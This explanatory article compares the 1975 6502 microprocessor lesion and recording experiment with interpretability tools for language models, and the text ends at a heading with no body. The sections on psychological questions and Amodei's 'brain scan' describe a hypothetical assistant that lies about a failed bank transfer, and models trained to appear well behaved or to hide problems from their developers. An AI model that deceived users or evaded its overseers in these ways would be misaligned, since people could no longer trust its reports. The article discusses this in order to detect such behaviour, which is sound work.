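# Whether full internal access yields understanding: from the microprocessor experiment to language model interpretability

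## What full internal access is and what would count as understanding

Full internal access to a system is the ability to observe every part of it, alter any part, and rerun it exactly. Researchers have this access to artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Nobody has anything close to it for a brain. Many researchers hope this access will let them explain how a language model arrives at its answers, and some hope it will settle what a model believes, intends or feels. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) gives reason for caution. It applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated video-game chip, with complete access to the chip, and recovered little of how it works. Whether full access to language models will yield more understanding depends partly on what the access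 consists of and partly on what counts as understanding.

Engineers also call full internal access white-box access. Black-box, or behavioural, evidence comes only from a system's inputs and outputs, which are all an ordinary chatbot user has.

### What researchers can do with a language model

A language model takes in text, cut into fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model has many layers of simple units, often called neurons, between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of fixed numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them to improve the model's predictions,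 so nobody writes the weights by hand. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), repeats the researcher Chris Olah's saying that such systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Olah is a co-founder.

A trained language model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can read or overwrite any weight, record or overwrite any activation, and make as many copies as they can store. Running the model again with the same input and the same random seed for picking tokens repeats the same computation. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so outsiders' evidence about those models comes mostly from their inputs and outputs. Anyone with a large enough computer can download an open-weight model such as Qwen3-32B and have full internal access to it.

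*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note by Olah, compares access to an artificial neural network with access to a brain, though Olah says he doesn't know much about neuroscience. A neuroscientist can record only a limited number of neurons, with noise, for a limited time. Olah could record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, then record the same neurons again, unchanged. Neuroscientists have worked hard to map which neurons in a brain connect to which, but even a finished map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. A network's weights contain all of this information. Researchers can also silence or activate any neuron, edit single connections, and study the same network as colleagues elsewhere, so one group can check another's finding about a particular neuron.

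Two of Olah's advantages apply best to the image networks studied at the time. Those networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so they have far fewer distinct neurons. The early layers of one well-studied network have about 1,000, while the first visual area of the human brain has roughly 150 million. Researchers can also start from random noise and adjust the picture until a chosen neuron fires strongly, which shows what the neuron responds to rather than other features that tend to appear alongside it. Text is harder to adjust in this way because it comes in whole tokens, with nothing halfway between two words.

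Most of the list concerns how easy experiments are, but one claim goes further. Olah held that because all the weights are available and the rule for computing each neuron is known, "you can literally read algorithms directly off the weights", though he called this tricky. The microprocessor experiment bears on this step from having full access to a system to knowing how it works.

### The basic tools

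Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this work to reverse engineering a program that is available only as compiled machine code, without the programmer's names and comments. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. They also describe the reverse approach, in which researchers start with a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it.

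The oldest way to test a guess is ablation, which neuroscientists call a lesion. The researcher sets a part's activation to zero, or overwrites it with another value, and sees how the output changes. Olah's note mentions a game-playing network in which researchers used ablation to blind the player to one enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

Choosing the parts is harder. Single neurons look like the obvious unit, but early work found many that respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition: a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning patterns of activation that each stand for one concept. To find them they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations of the first. If $x$ is the list of activations at some point in the model,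 the autoencoder learns a large set of fixed patterns $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and approximates $x$ as

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where $b$ is a constant and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero on any given input. Training penalises both a poor approximation and too many active patterns. A person, or another AI system, then reads the passages on which a pattern is most active and gives it a label. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, among them one for hedging or hesitating. The same essay estimates that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

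*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) questions whether the second network is necessary. It argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Nick Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one accepts as "one thing".

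A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the usual test, that the subset alone should closely reproduce the full model's performance on that task. Amodei's example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which, together with one for "capital", activates Austin.

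A probe is a much simpler tool, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations from a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it also works on new sentences, the activations carry information that separates true from false, at least for sentences of that sort, but the model may not use that information. Steering instead changes the activations, by adding a chosen pattern to them while the model runs. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in conversations about other things.

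Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering patterns all need separate training or labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested plain neurons instead. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with the trained methods, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

### Four standards and a pocket calculator

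It is not obvious when the findings from these tools count as understanding. People who study cells, brains and networks have proposed several standards, and the example of a pocket calculator shows that someone can meet some of these standards and fail others.

In a 2002 essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik used repair as the test of understanding. Jonas and Kording describe a stricter, related test, in which one understands a part when one can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it. A technician can repair a calculator by swapping in spare boards until it works, without knowing how it adds. Building a new adding unit takes more knowledge, but only of what the old unit did, because any design that gives the same outputs for the same inputs will work.

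Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms "to successfully predict its behavior (even on arbitrary inputs)", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Prediction without knowledge of the mechanisms does not meet this definition. A child who has learned arithmetic can predict that a calculator will give 34 for 25 + 9, and can do the same for a million other sums, without knowing how the calculator works. The child's predictions fail only in unusual cases, such as when a simple calculator that keeps no more digits than it shows gives 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3. An engineer with the full wiring diagram and unlimited time could predict even these rounding errors by working through every transistor, and might never notice that the machine was adding. Everyone who holds a language model's weights is in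 the engineer's position, since they can predict its output perfectly by running it. Prediction is therefore evidence of understanding only when it is made with something much smaller than the model.

One standard for understanding is a short description that is also faithful, meaning that it matches what the system computes. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a complete causal account of a complex system would be too burdensome to explain anything, so an explanation has to leave things out. We can test what remains by intervening on the system. For example, "it adds one column at a time and carries when a column exceeds nine" is a short account of what happens inside a calculator. If it is right, cutting the wire that holds the carry should make the calculator return 24 for 25 + 9. This test can't check the description "it adds", which makes no claim about the inside. But "it adds" is shorter,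 and there is no agreed way to weigh brevity against faithfulness. That hardly matters for a calculator, but for a model with millions of features it determines whether any account short enough for a person to follow can count as faithful.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr asked for three descriptions of a machine, now known as Marr's levels of analysis, and illustrated them with a cash register. The top level states what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and that returning an item cancels its price. A cash register adds because these four conditions single out addition. The middle level gives the procedure and how the machine represents numbers. The bottom level gives the physical parts, which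 may be transistors or cogs. Marr also mentions a machine that plays noughts and crosses and is made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

The levels constrain each other only loosely. Most pocket calculators store each decimal digit separately, so 37 becomes 0011 0111, a code for 3 followed by a code for 7. A general-purpose computer usually converts the whole number to binary, 100101. They give the same sums by different procedures, and nobody could work out which procedure was in use from a complete theory of addition, though they sometimes could from the machine's behaviour. Many programming languages return 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2, because binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, while a machine that works in decimal returns 0.3. Marr observed that different procedures tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and he used evidence of that kind, from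 human vision, to reject one of his own theories.

Marr thought the top level was the one researchers most needed and most neglected, and he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. In the same chapter, he argued that finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would show that it exists, but not why it is there or how other cells produce it. The same is true of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is one reason researchers moved on from lists of features to circuits. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* applies Marr's scheme to brains and concludes that an account of a mechanism must cover more than the physical parts alone or the procedure alone. Language models pose a difficulty that the cash register does not. Their designers know the training task, which was mostly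 to predict the next token, but cannot tell from it what problem any particular part of the model has come to solve.

### Psychological questions

A psychological question is about what a system believes, wants, intends, feels or knows about itself. A calculator raises no such questions. If it shows 24 for 25 + 9 and the technician finds a broken carry wire, that fault fully explains the error.

Suppose instead that a language model assistant reports that a bank transfer went through when it failed. The model may have misread the bank's reply. Or its activations may have carried the information that the transfer failed, and it may have produced the false report because that was more likely to satisfy the user. Most people would call only the second case a lie, though the report is identical in both. Internal access could help distinguish them, since a probe might show whether the information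 was present and ablation might show whether it affected the report. But concluding that the model believed the transfer had failed and meant to deceive also requires a view of what belief and intention are. Someone who holds that a belief is a state with the right role in the right procedure will think an answer at Marr's middle level settles the question. Others have argued that no physical description is enough by itself to establish what a system believes or intends. None of the four standards mentions belief or intention, so two people could agree that a model meets all of them and still disagree about whether it lied.

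Researchers at the companies use their tools to ask such questions anyway. Anthropic describes one of its methods as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and lists a study of emotion concepts in its models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's investigations of misbehaving models often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### The hope at its strongest

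Amodei's essay makes the boldest case for what internal access could do. He hopes for a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and weaknesses that let users trick a model past its safeguards. The scan would also identify the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and after prescribing a drug.

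The argument for looking inside a model is that its behaviour is least reliable as evidence where the stakes are highest. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers provide some evidence, but a deceiver will give reassuring ones. Training makes this worse, since it could teach a model to appear well behaved without being so. Internal evidence would provide an independent check, but only if developers do not train the model against it. The essay extends the argument to a model's welfare. The model's own reports are poor evidence because training might accidentally teach it to pretend to be fine, so interpretability would be crucial for judging how it fares.

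Amodei wrote that he "would bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). Anthropic's goal was to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei saw this as urgent because he forecast that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before anyone could interpret them.

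The scan requires less than full understanding by the standards above. A radiologist can spot a tumour without a theory of how the brain produces speech, and a scan that reliably flagged dishonest models would be worth having even if nobody could describe the procedures those models follow. Researchers do need some way to check the scan's results, and for lying or power-seeking that means cases where they already know from other evidence what the model was doing.

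Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved towards this more modest aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help solve directly. In December 2026 Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, from "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Internal evidence has also become more urgent since Amodei wrote because, according to Lindsey, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less of it.

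## The 2017 experiment on a video-game microprocessor

The simplest way to check a method for studying a system's internals is to run a known-answer test, which means trying the method on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording ran one on the standard methods of neuroscience, using a 1975 computer chip in place of a brain. Two earlier writers had imagined such tests but had not run them.

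### A radio and a desktop computer

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) described his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it. They had published more than 23,000 on a single protein that suppresses tumours, yet its function seemed only to grow more mysterious. Lazebnik suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems. To find it, he followed a school mathematics teacher's advice and applied the approach to a problem with a known solution, a broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

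In the essay, imaginary biologists who know only that a radio should play music buy many working radios and open them. They sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles to see which damage changes the sound. One of them finds a wire whose loss stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire turns out to be the only link between a long extendable rod and the rest of the radio, and the rod becomes the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere then finds a graphite object that some radios need instead of the rod, and names it the Really Important Component. Supporters of the two parts argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which one a radio needs. An engineer would probably guess that the rod and the graphite object are aerials for different wavebands, but nobody could learn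 that from the removals alone.

The biologists end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. With it they can mend a radio in which one component has visibly burnt out. They can't mend one in which several adjustable components are out of tune, because that fault changes neither how the parts look nor how they connect. An engineer could fix both radios, and Lazebnik put the difference down to language. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the electrical value of each component, so an engineer can calculate what a circuit will do and can spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. Biologists' diagrams tended to have a favourite protein in the middle and arrows to everything else. (Lazebnik had lost the diagram for his own radio, which he gave as part of the reason it was still broken.)

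Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, applied the joke to neuroscience. One researcher puts a cap of electrodes on a computer's motherboard and finds that voltages around the disk controller rise when the machine uses its disk. Others photograph the heat from each part and call the processor a "hub" because its activity rises and falls with that of many other parts. After comparing 25 healthy computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, they can diagnose the fault in new machines. A researcher with a very fine electrode finds a spot on the processor that responds weakly to certain numbers and concludes that the region represents numbers, when the spot actually carries one bit in the arithmetic unit. A neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and shows that the ones with bad displays share damage to the video card.

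Most of these findings are true, and a repair shop could use the test for broken disk controllers. Brown complained that nobody could build a computer from the findings. In Brown's view, neuroscientists had come to ask which regions are active during which task, when they should have been asking which mechanisms could reproduce what the brain does. But Lazebnik and Brown chose what their invented researchers would find, so a sceptic could reply that real methods, applied to a real machine, would do better.

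### The chip and its simulation

Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical version ran the Atari VCS games console. A small team had drawn the 6502 by hand on drafting boards, so no digital plan of it existed. James, Silverman and Silverman reconstructed one from the chip itself (*Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, 2010). They photographed the surface through a microscope, stripped the chip down to its lowest layer and photographed it again. Then they traced every feature in each layer as a polygon and worked out the connections from where the polygons overlapped. They made eight errors among more than 20,000 components and corrected them all.

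The resulting wiring diagram contains 3,510 transistors. Each is a switch with three terminals, and a voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between the other two. The team also inferred 1,018 transistors of a simpler kind, which hold a wire at a high voltage unless something pulls it low. A program can use the diagram to compute the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire as the chip runs. The team mapped the Atari's graphics chip the same way. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, the two simulated chips together ran real Atari games, which is good evidence that the wiring diagram is right.

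Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They also tried Asteroids, but it did not reliably produce pictures. The chip only started each game up, and nobody played them, because the simulation ran at about a thousandth of the real chip's speed and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware. The simulation still produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, which had no noise and covered every transistor.

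On the project page *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explained why the researchers wanted such a system. Neuroscientists needed the right data to test their methods of analysis, but needed tested methods to know which data were right. A chip avoided this problem because people had designed it at every level, so the researchers could check each finding against how the chip was known to work.

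### What an engineer knows about it

An engineer would start by explaining that everything a game does comes from one cycle, which the chip repeats hundreds of thousands of times a second. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. An instruction might be to add a number from memory to the number in the accumulator, one of a few small stores called registers. The decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that switch parts of the chip on and off. One of these parts, the arithmetic logic unit, does the addition, and a later instruction may send the result back to memory.

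One level down, the arithmetic logic unit contains an adder that works on eight binary digits at once. It consists of eight one-bit adders in a row. Each takes a digit from each number, $a$ and $b$, and a carry $c$ from the column to its right, and produces a digit of the answer, $s$, and a carry for the next column, $c'$:

$$s = a \oplus b \oplus c, \qquad c' = 1 \text{ if at least two of } a, b, c \text{ are } 1.$$

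The symbol $\oplus$ stands for "exclusive or", so $s$ is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1.

A one-bit adder consists of logic gates. A NAND gate, for example, gives 0 when both its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. In a chip of this kind, two transistors in a row link the gate's output to ground, and one of the simpler transistors links it to the power supply. The output falls to 0 only when both transistors in the row are on. *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013) explains that the chip uses NAND and NOR gates heavily because they are much easier to make from transistors than AND and OR gates.

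The engineer can move from any of these levels to the next and ignore most of the detail below the level in use. Someone who knows that a block is an adder does not need to follow its transistors. Engineers also know that other arrangements would do the same job. *Notes on the Intel 8086 processor's arithmetic-logic unit* (2026) describes the 6502 as having a separate circuit for addition and for each logical operation, with a selector that passes on the result the instruction needs. The Intel 8085, a rival to the 6502, uses one shared group of gates for all these operations. Jonas and Kording hoped that neuroscience methods would lead towards an account like this one, which explains how small circuits combine to form a machine that can run any program.

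### Sorting transistors by their wiring

The first analysis used only the wiring diagram. In an earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015), the same two researchers had presented an algorithm that sorts neurons into types. It assumes that the chance of a connection between two units depends only on their types and the distance between them. If $c_i$ is the type of unit $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance from unit $i$ to unit $j$, then

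$$P(i \text{ connects to } j) = f(d_{ij};\, c_i, c_j).$$

The algorithm searches for the cell types that make the observed wiring most probable, and it infers the number of types as it runs. On 950 cells from a mouse retina, its types roughly matched the broad classes anatomists had defined by hand, but it missed many finer distinctions.

The researchers applied the method to the area of the chip that holds three registers. One type it found consists of transistors that keep a stored value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Two others consist mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controls the movement of data between the registers and a shared set of wires.

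The 2015 paper presented this as a success, because a chip designer would recognise the types. Jonas and Kording reprinted the result two years later and called it "superficially impressive". Both judgements are fair, because the algorithm sorted parts by their place in the wiring, as intended, but someone with only its output would not know that the area stores three numbers, or what the chip does with them. The researchers also needed the original schematics to identify each type of transistor. The simulation and every later analysis still depended on the wiring diagram.

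### Breaking one transistor at a time

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and started each of the three games. They counted a game as unharmed if the chip got far enough to draw the first picture. Breaking any one of 1,565 transistors harmed none of the games, and breaking any one of 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 transistors were necessary for only two games, and 186 for only one. These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors. The May 2016 preprint has the same counts, and neither version explains the discrepancy, but it doesn't affect the argument.

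Jonas and Kording called it "grossly misleading" to conclude from these 186 transistors that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor, though a neuroscientist who found similar parts in a brain might draw that kind of conclusion. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that any program can use. A list of the ones that matter to Donkey Kong would probably not help identify the ones that matter to a fourth game.

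A part with a general job can appear to have a very specific one, as in an adder for two-digit binary numbers. In binary, 1 is 01, 2 is 10 and 3 is 11. To compute 2 + 1, the adder adds 0 and 1 in the right-hand column and 1 and 0 in the left-hand column, and gets 11, or 3, without carrying. To compute 3 + 1, it adds 1 and 1 in the right-hand column, writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column is then 1 + 0 plus the carried 1, which makes 10, so the answer is 100, or 4.

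Now suppose that a fault holds the wire between the two columns at 0, so that the carry never arrives. The adder still gets 2 + 1 right. For 3 + 1 it writes 0 on the right and 1 on the left, which is 10, or 2. A researcher whose only two "behaviours" were 2 + 1 and 3 + 1 would report a part that is necessary for 3 + 1 and irrelevant to 2 + 1. If the fault held the same wire at 1 instead, the researcher would report the opposite:

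| Sum | Working adder | Carry stuck at 0 | Carry stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Both reports would be accurate about what happened, and anyone could reproduce the result. The mistake is to infer "this is for 3 + 1" from "the adder fails at 3 + 1 without this". The wire actually signals to the left-hand column that both right-hand digits were 1. A Donkey Kong transistor could arise in the same way if the broken part affected only certain combinations of numbers and only Donkey Kong happened to use them while starting up.

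The chip study had two further weaknesses of this sort. It used only one kind of damage, and the table shows how much can depend on that choice. Its measure of harm was also very coarse. A fault that ruined the game just after the first picture would have counted as harmless, so some of the 1,565 "harmless" transistors may well matter. Finer measurements would have given a more accurate list of the transistors each game needs. Even with a perfect list, there would still have been a gulf between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how that transistor helps the chip compute. Jonas called this gulf "incredibly vast" in the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

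### Watching single transistors and small groups

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning the stimulus that makes it fire most. To copy this, Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", the brief electrical pulse of a neuron. They compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the pixel that the chip had just displayed in Space Invaders. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some were most active at one brightness, and others responded to brightness in more complicated ways.

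The researchers showed five of these transistors as examples, and they knew from the chip's design that none was directly connected with brightness. Their best guess was that the stages of a game differ both in what is on the screen and in what the processor is doing, so a transistor that is active during a dark stage would appear to respond to dark pixels. The same risk arises when researchers label a feature in a language model by reading the passages on which it is most active, so they need a further test of whether the label describes the feature's role.

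Jonas and Kording next analyzed a group of 64 transistors with typical rates of activity. For each moment in the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders, they recorded which of the transistors had fired, a pattern that neuroscientists call a spike word. The transistors did not appear to act independently, even though almost every pair was uncorrelated or nearly so. When the researchers shuffled the data to simulate independent transistors, the number firing together was very different from the number in the original data.

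Logic gates can easily produce this combination. Suppose two wires carry random digits and a third carries their exclusive or, as the answer digit of an adder does when no carry comes in. Any two of the wires look independent, since knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Yet the first two always determine the third, so the number of 1s across all three is always 0 or 2. If the three wires were independent, the number would be 1 or 3 half the time.

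Earlier researchers had found that pairs of real neurons were only weakly correlated, while the group as a whole was strongly coordinated. Many neuroscientists took this as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip's transistors interact in much simpler ways, yet their statistics were very similar. The analysis correctly detected that the transistors were coordinated, but it did not identify which transistors drive which others or what any of them compute.

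### Averaging over regions

Much of what neuroscientists know about living human brains comes from instruments that average over large numbers of cells. Jonas and Kording imitated these instruments by adding up the switching within each of several regions of the chip while it started Donkey Kong, then smoothing the totals over time. The results looked much like brain recordings. Slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, roughly following the power law seen in brain recordings, and different regions had their own rhythms.

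The 6502's rhythms reflect the repetition in its program, but their exact frequencies and locations are side effects of the computation, and an engineer could fully explain the chip without mentioning them. Some neuroscientists read a power law like the chip's as a sign that the brain keeps itself poised between order and disorder, and read rhythms as a clue to how regions communicate, but neither interpretation fits the 6502. The researchers knew exactly how the chip works, yet they had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies. Because thousands of identical switches can produce a smooth, brain-like spectrum, finding one in a brain is weak evidence about what the brain is made of or how it computes.

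Jonas and Kording then asked which regions influence which, using a method called Granger causality. It compares two ways of predicting a signal $Y$. One uses only the past of $Y$, and the other also uses the past of a second signal $X$:

$$Y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i Y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

$$Y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha'_i Y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \beta_i X_{t-i} + \varepsilon'_t$$

Here $p$ is the number of past moments used in the prediction, which was 20 in this study. If the errors $\varepsilon'$ in the second equation are reliably smaller than the errors $\varepsilon$ in the first, then $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$. This does not establish that $X$ causes $Y$ in the ordinary sense. A falling barometer Granger-causes a storm because it helps to predict it, but it does not produce the storm. The version that Jonas and Kording used also includes the past of the other recorded regions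 in both equations, so $X$ counts only if it adds information that those regions do not provide. This helps only if the recordings include the true common cause.

The five regions covered two parts of the instruction decoder, the registers, the accumulator and the status bits, which record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero. The arrows from the decoder to the status bits and from the registers to the accumulator were correct. But in Donkey Kong, the method found communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and in Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. This was still one of the more successful analyses, since a rough map of influences is at least a step towards an engineer's block diagram. However, the researchers could tell the true arrows from the false ones only because they already had the block diagram.

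### Recording every transistor at once

The last analysis made the fullest use of the data. Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors together and looked for a few underlying patterns that could account for most of the activity. They put the recording of Space Invaders into a table $X$, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and approximated it as

$$X \approx WH.$$

$W$ gives how much each transistor contributes to each of six components, and $H$ gives the strength of each component at each moment. Neither contains negative numbers. The researchers tried different numbers of components and chose six because the results were easiest to interpret. Sparse autoencoders do a similar decomposition for language models, but with millions of patterns instead of six.

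They then compared each component's rise and fall with 25 signals inside the chip whose purposes they knew. One component closely followed the chip's clock, the regular pulse that keeps its parts in step. Another followed the clock's second phase, which runs opposite to the first. A third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

These were real discoveries, since someone who had never seen a computer could have learned from the components that the chip has a two-part beat and switches between two modes. To learn that the modes were reading and writing, they would have needed the list of known signals or another experiment. Neither fact explains much about what the chip does with the numbers it reads. The clock and the read-write signal are easy to find because they affect much of the chip at once. In the 2016 preprint, Jonas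 and Kording remarked that much cruder recordings would probably have revealed them too.

The researchers gave several reasons why the factorisation had recovered so little. The chip only started up three games, so many of its functions never appeared in the data. The method could only add patterns together, but a NAND gate's output is not a sum of its inputs. It also produced a flat list of components, while the chip has parts within parts.

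### What would have helped

Jonas and Kording wrote of neuroscientists studying a microprocessor that "they would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking", which leaves open whether other approaches could succeed. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, according to Science News, some neuroscientists in the audience said they had thought of the idea ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Part of the dispute is about whether a chip resembles a brain closely enough for the result to apply to brains. Jonas and Kording advised caution about this, but they also asked why anyone should expect a method that fails on a simple processor to succeed on a brain. Lazebnik had made the same argument about radios and cells.

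The published version of the paper, unlike the preprint, ends with suggestions for how researchers could have understood the chip better. The first is to control which code the processor runs. If it repeated one piece of arithmetic, a lesion would reveal much more about the part it damaged. In the two-digit adder, a researcher who could choose the inputs would try all sixteen possible sums. With the carry stuck at 0, four of them fail: 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 3 + 3. In each case both numbers are odd and the answer is too small by 2. This pattern is a much better clue than "necessary for 3 + 1", and a researcher who knew binary could use it to work out what the wire does.

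Jonas and Kording could observe and alter everything in the simulated chip, but they deliberately limited themselves to the kinds of experiment and analysis that neuroscientists use. They could in principle have run their own code on the chip, but they used only the games, noting that neuroscientists cannot load a simple program into an animal. Their results show that these methods recover little even from perfect data, but not how much someone could learn by using full internal access in every way it allows.

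A second suggestion is to start with a better theory. If the researchers had not known how the chip worked but had suspected that it contained adders, they could have looked for them by isolating one region, feeding it chosen inputs and checking whether its outputs were sums. Jonas similarly warned in Science News against collecting large datasets without theories that the data could confirm or refute.

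People who start with the right theory get further with the same chip. *The 6502 microprocessor chip* traces one small circuit, which signals when a sum does not fit, from its purpose to its transistors. In the usual code for positive and negative numbers, eight binary digits can represent −128 to 127, so 100 + 100 comes out as −56. This error, called overflow, can happen only when two numbers of the same sign give an answer of the opposite sign. The chip detects it with three gates, using the carry into the leftmost column and the outputs of a NAND and a NOR gate that already combine the leftmost digits for other purposes. Anyone who knows what overflow is can check that the three gates detect it. Someone with only the results of lesions would find this much harder, partly because damage to the shared NAND or NOR gate could also disrupt other operations.

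This example also shows how much the method depends on having the right idea in advance. Engineers knew what a processor's arithmetic unit has to do before they looked at this one. For the brain, Jonas and Kording thought the number of possible theories was "unbelievably large". They reasoned that if the brain is simple, someone may eventually guess the right theory and confirm it by experiment, but if it is not, guessing and testing may never find it.

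Their remaining suggestions concern data analysis. They wanted methods that search explicitly for hierarchy, which might group transistors into gates, gates into one-bit adders and one-bit adders into an arithmetic unit. They also suggested combining data from several processors, which might help to separate what a processor has to do from how one team designed it. The search could not rely on layout alone, because a method that had learned to recognise the 6502's separate circuits for addition and logic would find nothing arranged that way in the Intel 8085.

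## Whether the chip is a fair stand-in for brains and trained networks

A method that fails on the 6502 might still work on a brain or a language model if those systems differ from the chip in a way that helps the method. Critics of the experiment have named several differences, some of which would make a brain easier to study than a chip and some harder. A trained network resembles a brain in some of these respects and a chip in others, so an objection to the experiment that holds for brains may not hold for language models.

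### Variation, backup circuits and learning

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A brain can respond differently to the same situation, while a computer should respond the same way every time. A brain also has spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and its connections change whenever it learns. Evolution has specialised it over millions of years for skills such as spotting an angry face, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to an exact specification. Sejnowski saw no reason to expect methods for understanding one to work on the other.

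Jonas and Kording answered that brains and processors both consist of many small units, which can form specialised modules that route information flexibly and hold memories. They could have added that most of the differences Sejnowski raised make the brain harder to analyse, so they give a method that failed on the chip no better chance on a brain. Variable responses add noise to every recording. If a spare circuit takes over from a damaged one, a lesion study will show no harm and miss what the damaged part did. A map of connections goes out of date as the animal learns. Only the difference in origins could help the methods, because a brain region that evolved to handle faces may have activity that tracks faces, whereas no part of the 6502 evolved to track anything in Donkey Kong.

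Like the chip, a language model is convenient to study because its weights stay fixed during the research and it repeats its computations exactly. Unlike the chip, it has something like spare circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A model's origin is also closer to a brain's than to a chip's, since nobody drew its connections by hand.

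### Better methods on the same chip

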